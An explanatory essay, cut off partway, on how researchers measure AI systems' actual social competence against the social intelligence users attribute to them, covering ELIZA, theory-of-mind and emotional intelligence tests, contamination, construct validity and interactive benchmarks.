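# Perceived and actual social competence in AI systems: how each is measured and how far they agree

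## What a system can do socially and what people believe it can do

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and deal with them effectively. Psychologists have studied it in humans since the early twentieth century. Engineers have tried for several decades to build parts of it into machines, first into rule-based dialogue programs and social robots, and more recently into chatbots that run on large language models. Many people who use these systems call them socially intelligent, which may or may not be correct.

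An evaluation can measure a system's tested social competence or its attributed social intelligence. Tested social competence is how well the system performs social tasks, scored against a criterion other than the impression it makes. If the task is to name what a woman in a video feels, the criterion might be what she reported at the time, and in a negotiation it might be the terms the system obtained. Attributed social intelligence, also called perceived social intelligence, is the set of social abilities people believe the system has. These beliefs show in their ratings, their predictions of what the system will get right, and choices such as whether to take its advice about a friend. Two users of the same chatbot can hold opposite beliefs about its social abilities, even though its test score is the same.

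Whether the system feels or understands anything inwardly is a separate question from what it can do socially and what people believe it can do. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, illustrates this. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese, so well that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle held that the man still understands no Chinese. Other philosophers disagree, but both sides accept that the answers are good and that the people outside are convinced, so even a perfect test score and a perfect rating would not settle the dispute.

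### The component skills

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished skill with people from skill with ideas and objects, and psychologists have argued ever since about what skill with people includes. AI researchers often borrow models that psychologists developed for humans. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) takes five competencies from one such model and adds interaction as a sixth.

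A dinner party illustrates each of these. Social perception is picking up signals, such as a guest going quiet and looking at her plate. Social knowledge covers facts and norms, such as the rule against asking a guest about money at the table. Social memory holds what one has learned about particular people, here that this guest lost her job in March. Social reasoning combines signals and background to conclude that a joke about lazy colleagues hurt her. Social creativity, in this model, is the ability to think through how a social situation would go if things were different, for instance if she didn't know that the others had heard about her job loss. Some researchers call this theory of mind. Social interaction is responding in the moment by changing the subject, watching how she takes it and adjusting again.

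Developers have not given these skills equal attention. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a review of systems that interpret human behaviour from several kinds of input, found that all of them implemented social perception, 98% social knowledge and 95% social reasoning, but only 42% implemented social interaction and 18% social creativity. The definition of social intelligence includes both understanding people and dealing with them, and most of the reviewed systems attempt only the understanding. These figures count what designers tried to build and don't measure how well it works.

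It seems safer to ask about one social skill at a time than to use one score for the whole list, both when testing a system and when asking users what they think of it. *New Findings About Social Intelligence* (2013) reports two studies of people, with 127 and 190 participants, using a test battery that measured social understanding, memory and perception through video, sound, pictures and text. The results did not support a general factor of social intelligence, meaning a common ability that would make people who do well on one kind of task likely to do well on the others. Scores on the memory and perception tasks correlated with academic intelligence, while social understanding was distinct from it. This is one battery with two modest samples, and the paper describes social intelligence as a construct that psychologists have yet to establish clearly. But if a general social ability is doubtful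 in people, there is even less reason to assume one in a machine that learned very differently.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The skill that researchers have tested most famously is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel. The standard test for it is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced for young children in 1983. The best-known version comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*

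An experimenter acts out a story for a child with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Leslie (2000) explains that to give the right answer, the basket, the child has to consider both what Sally wants (the marble) and what she believes (that it is still where she left it). The belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child who ignored Sally's mind and pointed to the marble would also be right.

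The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, so that a child who lost track of the story is not counted as having misjudged Sally's belief. In Baron-Cohen and colleagues' experiment, every child answered both correctly. The belief question was asked in two trials. Both were passed by 23 of 27 typically developing children, whose average age was four years and five months, and by 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but by only 4 of 20 autistic children. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was.

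The four autistic children who passed correctly predicted where Sally would search, although by the definition of their diagnosis they had serious social difficulties. Baron-Cohen and colleagues had allowed for this in advance because they held that social competence must depend on many factors. Passing such a test is therefore evidence about one component of social competence, and only weak evidence that the child or machine can comfort a friend or settle a quarrel.

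### ELIZA and the credit that users supply

The classic case of people attributing social competence to a system that lacks it is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's statements as questions. Weizenbaum (1966) described the full mechanism in *ELIZA*. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. It then split the sentence using a template attached to that keyword and inserted some of the pieces into a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", kept whatever was between them, and printed "What makes you think I hate you", and it would have treated any other verb the same way. When it found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or brought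 back something the user had typed earlier.

Some ELIZA users were nevertheless very hard to convince that they were not corresponding with a human. Weizenbaum later recalled that his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. The tendency to see understanding in a program's output on so little evidence is now called the ELIZA effect. In a 2023 Turing test, ELIZA still did better than one of the language models behind ChatGPT.

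Weizenbaum's explanation was based on ELIZA's role as a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and Weizenbaum called the knowledge, insight and reasoning they found in it "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Users need not be unusually gullible to do this. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that the illusion depends on how people interpret each other in every conversation, filling in what the other party must have meant.

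By 1962, Weizenbaum was already thinking about the gap between how well a program performs and how well it seems to perform. Shrager quotes an article from that year about a program for a board game, in which Weizenbaum proposed, with some sarcasm, scoring the author of an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers who were fooled by the time they took to catch on. This score measures only what observers attribute to the program, not how well it plays. On Shrager's reading, ELIZA was meant less as a chatbot than as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines. One experiment Weizenbaum sketched but never ran was to tell people they were talking to a machine and find out what they came to believe about it.

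### Being polite to a machine

ELIZA at least produced sentences that a person might have typed. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University made a broader claim, known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). They argued that people automatically apply the social rules they use with each other to computers, even plain ones, and even though they know that a computer has no feelings.

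Their 1994 politeness experiment relied on people's tendency to judge someone more kindly to their face than in front of a third party. Participants took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some rated the session on that same computer and others on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, but each group had only ten members. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7.

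Heyselaar suggests that the effect belongs to new technology and fades as people get used to it. That may be right, but Heyselaar also raises another explanation that the replication doesn't rule out. People today may assume that all computers share their data, and so may have been polite on both machines. The replication's two averages of 5.7 are close to the polite group's 5.6 in the original. This fits the second explanation, but a comparison across thirty years and two different samples is weak evidence. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the effect to hold for chatbots, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. This is a reasonable guess that needs its own experiment.

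Even when people behave socially towards a machine, their behaviour is poor evidence of what they think it can do. Heyselaar distinguishes the automatic social response from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics. Judging a machine's social ability is different from both. A user may type "please" to a chatbot, as Mathur, Liang and colleagues note in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), and still not consider it socially intelligent because it keeps misreading sarcasm. Another user may give a chatbot curt orders but trust it completely to interpret a message from an ex-husband.

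Politeness can also affect the ratings. Participants in the politeness experiment rated adjectives that included "competent" and "knowledgeable" as well as "friendly". If CASA holds for chatbots, the ratings a chatbot collects about itself will reflect some politeness as well as what users believe.

### Two chatbots

In a thought experiment, a woman wants to hold her wedding on the weekend of her sister's fortieth birthday. She asks her sister, who minds a great deal but texts back, "Fine. Do what you want." The woman pastes the exchange into a chatbot and asks whether she can book the venue.

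Chatbot A, which reads people well but writes flatly, replies that the sister probably objects and that the woman should ask again before she books. Chatbot B writes warmly but guesses, so it congratulates her on having such a generous sister and wishes her a wonderful day.

Suppose a researcher collects a hundred such messages and learns from the senders that half meant what they wrote and half did not. A classifies 85 correctly, and B classifies 50 correctly, the number expected from guessing. The researcher also lets users chat with each system and then asks them how many of the hundred it will get right. They predict 60 for A and 80 for B. The attribution gap is the success people predict for a system on an ability, minus its measured success. For A it is 60 − 85 = −25 percentage points, which is under-attribution. For B it is 80 − 50 = +30 points, which is over-attribution. These numbers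 are invented, but researchers can calculate the gap in any study that collects both quantities on the same items.

A and B are two of four possible cases. The other two are a warm chatbot that reads people well and a flat one that guesses. The table lists what the user risks in each case.

| | Users credit it with reading people well | Users do not credit it |
|---|---|---|
| **It reads people well** | A warm and accurate chatbot. The user relies on it and is mostly right to. She may stop checking, so its remaining errors get through, and she may trust it with tasks that nobody has tested. | Chatbot A. The user brushes aside a correct warning, books the venue and hurts her sister. She may also switch to B. |
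| **It guesses** | Chatbot B. The user acts with confidence on a coin toss, and may not go back to the one person who knows the answer. | A flat and inaccurate chatbot. The user ignores it and loses a little time. She may later dismiss a better system because of this one. |

Which mismatch is worse depends on the stakes and on what the user would have done otherwise. B seems more dangerous for someone who would otherwise have phoned her sister. A's failure does more harm when the user has nobody else to ask and good advice goes to waste. In both cases the user may never find out that something went wrong, since a hurt sister does not always say so. The woman also can't tell from the replies alone whether her chatbot understands people or is guessing, because A's caution and B's congratulations are both plausible answers to that text message.

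A fair objection to the example is that writing warmly is also a social skill, since it is part of dealing with people effectively, and A lacks it. The definitions can accommodate this if researchers test warmth by something other than how much users like it, such as whether upset users go on to have the difficult conversation they were avoiding. B might well do better than A on that test while failing at reading messages. Each chatbot would then be competent at one skill and not the other, and the table would need to be filled in separately for each skill.

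## Tests that ask a model about social situations

In the example of the two chatbots, the researcher could check each reading of a text message against what the sender had meant. In most published tests of social competence in language models, the model reads a short story and answers a question about it, and the evaluator compares the answer with a key. Because the characters are fictional, the key has to come from the logic of the story, a psychological theory or a panel of experts. Psychologists wrote most of these tests for people, and AI researchers adopted them because they come with a key and human scores for comparison.

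### False beliefs and faux pas

The false-belief task is easy to put into text. In a version that the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave to language models in 2023, a cat replaces Sally's marble. John puts the cat in a basket, Mark moves it to a box while John is at school, and the model must complete the sentence "John thinks that the cat is in the". The correct answer, "basket", follows from the story, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

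A faux pas question needs more interpretation. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, says "Oh, those curtains are horrible" and hopes that Jill will replace them. The reader must say whether somebody said something they should not have said, and finally whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The keyed answer to the last question is no. The reader has to infer that Jill is hurt and that Lisa did not know the curtains were new, because the story does not state either. The keyed answer depends on what people ordinarily assume, since Lisa could have known and been rude on purpose.

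*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used both tasks in a battery of five. The other three tested whether the reader understands hints, irony and "strange stories" about situations such as bluffs and misunderstandings. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B each took every test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. All three models and nearly all the people answered the false-belief questions correctly. GPT-4 did clearly better than the people on the strange stories and slightly better on irony and hints, but much worse on faux pas. GPT-3.5 got almost no faux pas items right. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, scored 100% on them in all but one chat.

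Both the low and the high faux pas scores were misleading. Nearly all of the GPT models' wrong answers were that the story gave too little information to tell whether Lisa knew. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 got every item right. Its low score seems to have come from caution about committing to an answer. LLaMA2-70B's high score was misleading because the keyed answer is "no" in every story, so a model that always answers "no" gets full marks. The researchers wrote new stories in three versions, where the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that she didn't, or left it open. People and both GPT models changed their answers to match the version. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same way whether the story implied knowledge or left the matter open, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, including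 those that had none.

These models date from 2023, and their scores are out of date. Including stories that call for the opposite answer is still useful, because without them LLaMA2-70B would have appeared better than people at recognising a faux pas.

### Emotional intelligence tests

In a typical item from an emotional intelligence test, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key comes from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how a person evaluates an event, but most readers will pick relief without knowing the theory.

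*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models scored on five emotional intelligence tests. ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average of the models, at 76%.

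| Test | What it asks | Source of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What a person feels, or what caused the feeling | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Which two emotions a longer story describes | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
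| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | What the test-taker would think when upset at work | Theory of helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What the test-taker would do about another person's emotion at work | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% |

The size of the models' lead depends on which people they are compared with. The human averages in the table come from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly on students. For another part of their project, Schlegel and colleagues gave the original tests, two of them shortened, to 467 people recruited online, who averaged 62%. The models would still be well ahead of this group.

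On the two workplace tests, people may also lose points for describing their own habits. In one item, your boss complains that you neglected your other projects while you finished an important one, and the test asks what you think. Someone who would brood about how unfair the boss is may say so and lose points. A model has no boss, so it can pick the options that look healthiest. This difference may account for some of the 30-point gap on these tests.

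### Situational judgement tests

Employers use situational judgement tests to select staff. The test describes a difficult situation, usually at work, and asks what one should do. In one item, two team members argue heatedly but factually about how to do a shared task. The options are to suggest an uninvolved colleague as mediator, to postpone the discussion, to refute the other person's arguments until he gives in, or to insist on one's own solution. The test-taker marks the best and the worst. The story alone doesn't determine which options those are, so the answer key is based on how effective 109 experienced team-development consultants thought each option would be.

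In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave this 12-item test to five chatbots in German, ten times each. Scores can run from −24 to +24, and random choice gives about 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5, you.com's assistant 16.8, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) 14.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 13.9. The human comparison group, 276 applicants for pilot positions, averaged 14.2. These applicants are a demanding comparison because they wanted the job and people like them tend to do well on such tests.

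The test is short and not very reliable in people (its internal consistency was between 0.44 and 0.67, and psychologists usually want at least 0.7), so small differences in score mean little. The averages also don't show that in the ninth situation, 59% of the applicants chose the action that the experts thought best, while no chatbot chose it in any of its ten runs. If the experts are right, someone who asks these chatbots about that kind of conflict will get the wrong advice, even if they ask repeatedly.

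A high score on an expert key means that the model agrees with those experts. The consultants rated what they thought would work, without observing the outcomes. Mittelstädt and colleagues add that the experts were Western and that people elsewhere may judge the same conflict differently.

### Newer batteries

The older tests no longer separate good models very well. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collected 46 types of theory-of-mind task, with 8,513 entries in Chinese and English, and tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The Llama-2 models got 45% to 55% right, while Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.1 got more than 80%. In the task types that earlier benchmarks already covered, 90% to 100% of the models answered correctly on a large share of the questions.

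The exception was a category about what another person can perceive, such as what they see from where they are standing. Median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the models share some systematic error or that there is a problem with the questions.

GPT-5.1 generated most of the items and was also one of the models tested. When its answer to an item differed from that of the human annotators, an expert revised or dropped the item, which may have removed some of the questions GPT-5.1 would have got wrong. The prompt also asked for only the letter of the answer, so the scores may understate what a model can do when it writes out its reasoning first.

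Published scores lag behind model releases. *OmniToM* (2026), another battery, reports scores for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. Scores for models released in 2026 are hard to find, so evaluators who need them will probably have to run the tests themselves.

### From a high score to an ability

It is tempting to conclude from such scores that a model "has theory of mind" or "is emotionally intelligent". This conclusion needs at least three premises:

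1. The model did not learn the answers to these items from its training data.
2. Small changes to an item would not throw the model off.
3. A test that measures the ability in people also measures it in a model.

If one of them is false, the model still got the score, but the score is much weaker evidence for the ability.

### Leaked items

Language models learn from text that comes largely from the internet, where the classic psychological tests have been discussed for decades. When test items appear in the training data, researchers call it contamination, and it is difficult to detect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports an audit of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, using three methods. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of 513 sampled questions. Rewording 100 questions so that they referred to their subject indirectly lowered six models'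 scores by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. A third method, which tests whether a model can reconstruct parts of a question, flagged 72.5%. These estimates are so far apart that it's hard to say how much contamination there was. MMLU isn't a social test, but the Sally–Anne test is better known than most MMLU questions, so it may well be in the training data too.

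Evaluators can protect a test from contamination by writing new items. Strachan and colleagues did this for all of their published tests, and GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) repeats the criticism that contamination inflated these results. The new items answer much of that criticism, but Keller and Eisenmann also cite a battery written from scratch on which GPT-4 scored about 10 points below people. By contrast, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 reached adult level on a new handwritten test of nested beliefs ("I think that you believe that she knows"). The difficulty of the items probably matters as well as their novelty.

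Another protection is to keep the answer key secret. Mittelstädt and colleagues chose their test for this reason, so the chatbots may have seen the situations but probably not the answers. The emotional intelligence results allow a rough check for leaked answers. The models led people by 18 to 26 points on the three tests whose complete item lists are online, and by 30 points on the two workplace tests, for which Schlegel and colleagues give no such list. If leaked answers explained the models' success, one would expect a larger lead on the tests with online lists, although the tests differ in other ways too.

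A model that has learned the plot of a false-belief story can still answer correctly when the wording changes. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, distinguish between memorising a story and memorising its template. Whether the story is about a marble or a cat, the right answer is always the original location. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) describes a benchmark that generates sequences of events and turns them into stories, so evaluators can control the plot as well as the wording.

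### Altered items

Kosinski's study reported that the best models of the time passed false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the plots of items from that study. In one original item, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer. Ullman changed the story so that Sam had no reason to believe the label, and recorded the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to each word as the ending of "She believes that the bag is full of".

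GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability when the bag was transparent. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the story about the cat, Mark had put the cat in the box himself, but when Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" 99%. An earlier version of the paper listed one more failure, which turned out to depend on a double space in the prompt.

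Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we suspect that it memorised the small ones rather than conclude that it is 99% able to multiply.

This argument assumes that people would pass the altered items easily, but when Strachan and colleagues gave such items to 757 people, they failed on half of the alterations. Pi and colleagues, whose work Keller and Eisenmann summarise, found that many of the models' errors disappear when the story says that Sam sees the popcorn through the transparent bag. A model that makes this kind of error may be able to track beliefs but fail to infer that Sam can see what is in the bag.

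Ullman has since accepted part of this. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write that altered items add demands that have nothing to do with other minds, so a model can be "wrong for the wrong reasons". They recommend testing people on the same items, and note that the models still did significantly worse than people on the altered items discussed here.

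The replies are more convincing for some alterations than for others. The transparent bag question requires some knowledge of materials, but the question about Mark requires almost none, since he moved the cat and only has to remember doing so. Failure on that question does seem to come from following a template.

Newer models do better. Ullman's items have been public since 2023, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested reasoning models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, that are trained to produce intermediate steps before they answer. These models withstood the changes more consistently than models without such training. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes the models more reliable at finding the right solution, and doubt that it gives them a new form of theory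 of mind.

How robust a model looks also depends on how hard someone searches for its weaknesses. Sahin and colleagues cite an experiment that used a program to search for difficult false-belief stories, on which accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Both are older models, but a newer model's success on published hard items would not prove that it is more robust, because a company can train a model on the items that its predecessor failed. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same after release.

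### Construct validity

Even if the items are new and the model copes with every alteration, the test may not measure in the model what it measures in people. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out several ways to assess it. A test has face validity if it looks as if it measures the ability, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of that ability. Scores should also correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of unrelated ones (discriminant validity). Criterion validity usually means that the scores predict something important outside the test, such as performance at work.

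Most of the evidence that the tests in this section predict behaviour comes from people. Situational judgement scores predict job performance in humans, but as Mittelstädt and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether chatbots with higher scores are also more helpful or empathetic elsewhere. There is some reason to doubt that they are. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases models with better scores behaved worse. These tests measure attitudes, and tests of skill might predict behaviour better, but this needs checking.

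A test can work for people and not for models because it relies on facts about people. The faux pas test can use the same correct answer for every story because few people would give that answer regardless of what they read, but LLaMA2-70B did roughly that. The false-belief task is difficult for children because they have to set aside what they know about where the marble is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model with no viewpoint of its own may have nothing to set aside. If so, the task is easy for the model for a reason that doesn't apply to children.

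Sahin and colleagues looked for the cause inside two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. They compared false-belief stories with two kinds of problem that involve no beliefs. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the model is asked what the photo shows. In the other, a few lines of Python copy a list and then change the original, and the model is asked whether the copy has changed too. Attention heads are components that pass information between parts of a text. The researchers took the output of single heads from one prompt and inserted it into the processing of another, which showed which heads influence the answer.

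In Qwen, one group of attention heads responded when a record of something no longer matched the current state of the world. Largely the same heads responded this way in all three tasks (correlations between 0.76 and 0.90). Adjusting these heads with a signal from the photograph stories shifted the answers about beliefs at least as much as a signal from the belief stories did. So in these models the false-belief task seems to measure, to a large extent, the ability to detect that a record is out of date. The human brain, by contrast, has a region that responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have processes specific to beliefs, and larger models may work differently.

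Hu and colleagues point out that people who say a model has theory of mind may mean either that its answers match human answers or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Matching answers are enough if we only want to know where Sally will look, but the computation affects where a model will go wrong. A mechanism that detects outdated records should also help with a colleague who missed an email, but there is no obvious reason it should help with a sister who texts "Fine" and means the opposite.

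Kosinski argued that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind, or the tests never measured it in children. Ullman replied that the tests can be valid for children without being valid for machines, because we have other reasons to think children's minds resemble ours. This seems right. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes further and argues for replacing human tests with ones designed for AI. A milder option is to keep the human items but validate them again on models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly holds that researchers must support a claim of construct validity with evidence before they interpret a score.

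### What a good score supports

It is safest to specify the model, the items and the comparison group when making a claim. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with team-development consultants about the best and worst responses to 12 workplace conflicts more often than 276 pilot applicants did. If a model also does well on new items, and on altered versions where the right answer changes, an evaluator can fairly say that it can infer what characters believe in short written stories. A claim about theory of mind in general would require similar results across many kinds of task, including the perception tasks on which the models in CogToM did so badly.

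Even then, the result covers only a model's answers to questions about other people. Mittelstädt and colleagues say their results don't show that a chatbot would itself behave in a socially competent way. A model can correctly predict what another agent will do (literal theory of mind) and still fail to adapt its own behaviour to that agent (functional theory of mind).

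## Tests that make a model act towards a partner

A tester shows a chatbot a text that a woman received from her sister, "Fine. Do what you want", and asks whether the sister minds about the wedding date. The chatbot says she probably does. Later the woman asks the same chatbot to write to her sister about the weekend, and its message begins, "So glad the date works for you!" The chatbot answered the question correctly but didn't use that answer when it wrote the message. A test consisting only of questions would miss this failure.

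Psychologists seldom need to test separately whether a person understands someone else's feelings and whether she acts on that understanding. Someone who can say that her sister is hurt will normally take this into account in what she writes next. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators can't assume this of language models, because a model's answers to different questions about one situation may not come from a single consistent line of reasoning.

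### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues introduced the distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) and functional theory of mind (responding rationally to what they do). They define a measure of each for a model that plays T rounds with a partner.

The literal measure is the distance between what the partner did and what the model predicted. In their experiments this is the percentage of wrong predictions, but the definition also covers predictions about beliefs, intentions or emotions. The functional measure is the model's regret:

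Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over the rounds t = 1 to T

Here rₜ is the reward the model got in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward it would have got from the best possible play against this partner. Zero regret means the model could not have done better. The formula doesn't include the model's predictions, so a model could in principle adapt perfectly to a partner without being able to say what the partner will do next.

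In rock, paper, scissors, a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the partner plays rock in all 100 rounds. After a few rounds, a model may correctly predict rock but still fail to play paper, the move that beats it.

| The model's reply to rock | Points | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | +1 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 2 |

A model that always plays paper ends with 100 points. A model that plays each move about equally often ends near 0, with an average regret of 1 per round, even if it correctly predicted "rock" every time.

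Several open models came close to doing that. The researchers paired each model with partners that always made the same move, and used separate prompts to ask for its prediction of the partner's move and for its own move. They also calculated how each model would have done if it had played the best reply to its own predictions. The table converts their regret figures into points per 100 rounds.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points if it had acted on its predictions | Points it got |
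|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 97% | 95 | 3 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92% | 88 | 14 |
| Falcon 40B | 96% | 94 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 95 | 46 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 96 | 92 |

The simple program at the bottom is not a language model. It keeps a table of past moves and learns by trial and error.

Playing all three moves equally often is the Nash equilibrium of this game, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Riemer and colleagues argue that this doesn't excuse the language models, because the strategy protects against the worst possible opponent and these models were facing one that never changed its move. They seem right, since someone who treats a cooperative colleague as a cunning rival shows little understanding of that colleague.

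Giving the model a prediction of its partner's move did not help much. When the prompt for Mixtral's move included its own prediction, which was right 92% of the time, its regret was 0.64 per round, compared with 0.54 without it. The researchers also told Llama-3 70B which move its partner was about to make. In this version, the moves were named with neutral letters, so the model had to work out from the rules which one wins. Its regret was 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed getting the highest score. The simple program had a regret of 0.08 without knowing the rules or the partner's move in advance.

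A model can also play well against partners whose moves it predicts poorly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, played slightly better than the simple program against partners that repeated one move, with a regret of 0.07, but it predicted only 64% of their moves correctly. Against a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the other player's last move, its regret was 0.91, hardly better than playing at random.

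These are open models from 2025 or earlier, and it would be surprising if the best models of 2026 lost to a partner that only plays rock. But if some models predict well but play badly while others do the reverse, an evaluator still can't tell from the prediction score alone how well a model plays.

A fair objection is that some users only want a prediction. The woman with the wedding can write to her sister herself, in which case the chatbot only needs to interpret the text message correctly. Riemer and colleagues accept this, but add that people who make the final decision themselves usually still find a recommended action useful.

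Other games provide similar evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played "Bach or Stravinsky". The two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, so the fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 could state this solution when asked, but didn't follow it when it played. The paper also describes Decrypto, a word-guessing game in which language models did worse than people and worse than a simple program that compares word meanings. The reasoning models did even worse than older models without reasoning training.

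### Judging someone by what she knows

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, found a gap of this kind without using games. In one of their two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
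3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

A correct answer to the first question provides all the information needed for the other two. Mary can't see through the can, so she will pay, and there is nothing wrong with that.

Language models drafted 3,600 such stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. They tested 21 models. GPT-4o-mini was right about what the character knew in 93% of the stories, about what she would do in 41%, and about whether her action was reasonable in 22%. The largest models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored more than 95% on what the character knew, but their accuracy dropped by at least 30% on what she would do. Only o1-preview scored more than 80% on that second question (84%).

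Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 22% means GPT-4o-mini usually called Mary's action unreasonable. It seems to have judged her by what the reader knows about the can.

A general leaning towards negative answers could also explain part of this gap. The character is unaware in every story, so the correct answer to the first question is always "no" and the correct answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model with this leaning would do well on the first and badly on the third, whatever it inferred about Mary. The same weakness let LLaMA2-70B score so well on faux pas stories. This leaning can't explain the whole gap, because the second question asks the model to choose between two actions and has no negative answer. Adding stories in which Mary does know about the mould would show how much of the gap remains.

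Even the third question only requires the model to give an opinion about Mary. To find out how it would treat someone, researchers have to give it a partner to interact with.

### How an interactive benchmark works

The best-known interactive benchmark is *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), built from 90 scenarios and 40 fictional characters. In 2025, *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* still called it the most authoritative benchmark in the field. Each test, called an episode, has four steps.

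1. **Scenario.** Both players read the same description of a situation. For example, one person is selling an antique chair for $100 on his patio, and another is interested in it.
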